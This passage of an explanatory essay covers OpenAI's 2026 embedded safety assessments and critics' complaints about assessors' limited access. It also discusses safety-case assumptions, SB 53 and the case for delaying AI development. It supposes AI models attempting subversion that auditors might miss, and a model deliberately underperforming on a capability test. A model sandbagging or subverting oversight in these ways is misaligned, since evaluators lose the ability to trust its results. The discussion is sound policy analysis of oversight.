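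The other assessors have different terms. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, beginning in early December. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It may not publish results about unreleased OpenAI models, but a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings.

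Critics doubt that this amounts to independent scrutiny. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, and cites a footnote in which the company admits that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage anyone who wants to report a problem discreetly. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say that the structure makes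 it easy for the company to hide things.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

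These limits matter more for a clean result than for a bad one. Finding an attempt at subversion in even the small part Apollo can see would disprove the claim that there were none, but the weight of finding nothing depends on how much Apollo saw. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that models have attempted subversion, and that Apollo would notice 80 per cent of attempts in the records it reads and raise no false alarms. With full access, a clean result lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. If Apollo sees only records that would contain 30 per cent of attempts, a clean result lowers it to only about 16 per cent. The probability could be higher still if OpenAI's choice of records happened to leave out the worst ones.

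Fixing this doesn't require any new theory. More access would fix it, and a list of what the company withheld would partly fix it, because a reader who knows which records are missing can narrow the claim to the records Apollo read.

### Better tests, stated assumptions or a slower pace

People who think better measurement will resolve the remaining doubts have good reason to fund it and the access evaluators need. The money is well spent only if a bad result would change what a company does. Greenblatt fears that some tests are useful for showing that a model is safe, but that no one would stop if the results showed danger.

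People who doubt a safety case's assumptions more than its tests could ask developers to state each assumption and say in advance which test result would make them abandon it. For example, a developer might assume that the next model will be no better than the present one at keeping secrets. If the new model scored above an agreed level on a test of that ability, the old safety case would no longer apply and the developer would delay the release. Such a rule stops developers from relying on an assumption after test results contradict it, but it does not prove the assumption true. It also would not help if a model deliberately underperformed on the test.

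California's SB 53 leans towards this kind of disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law lets companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while giving government bodies power to check their claims. According to the report, lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Collecting evidence now should improve later decisions, provided the serious harm does not come first.

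As a stopgap until the science of risk assessment matures, Westover would have the government restrict the use of AI in AI research, perhaps by barring models less than six months old or capping the computing power companies use for it. Meanwhile, companies would work on security and alignment, researchers would develop sounder ways to assess risk, and governments would try to agree on an international ban that would last until somebody knows how to build powerful AI safely.

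A view about measurement does not settle which of these is best. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if a company proceeds now, and q the probability if it waits. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and D the cost of waiting, waiting is better when

(p − q) × L > D

If a year's delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the delay is worthwhile only if the harm from the catastrophe (L) would be more than 200 times the harm from the delay (D). Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases soon will put a high value on D, while someone who counts future generations will put a very high value on L. They could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to delay.

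Delay could also increase the risk. If a less careful rival took the lead, q might be higher than p. Westover lists this as a minor objection to safety-case rules, and believes the United States is several months ahead of China. A short pause would fit within that lead, but a long one would need the international agreement he hopes for. Greenblatt doubts that companies can produce strong safety cases, yet he would not want a notably responsible company to pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from other companies.

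People also tolerate very different levels of risk. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Even 5 per cent is twenty times the limit Greenblatt proposed. Greenblatt chose his limit partly by weighing the harm of delay, including the deaths of roughly 0.7 per cent of the population each year. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wants AI systems to be as safe as people demand nuclear reactors to be, and says they would have to become "millions of times safer" to reach that level.

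Companies have begun to accept some delay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has postponed its next frontier pre-training run until at least January 2027 and will wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. Developers can run existing tests in two weeks, but they would need far longer to develop a new method if those tests turned out to rest on a false assumption.
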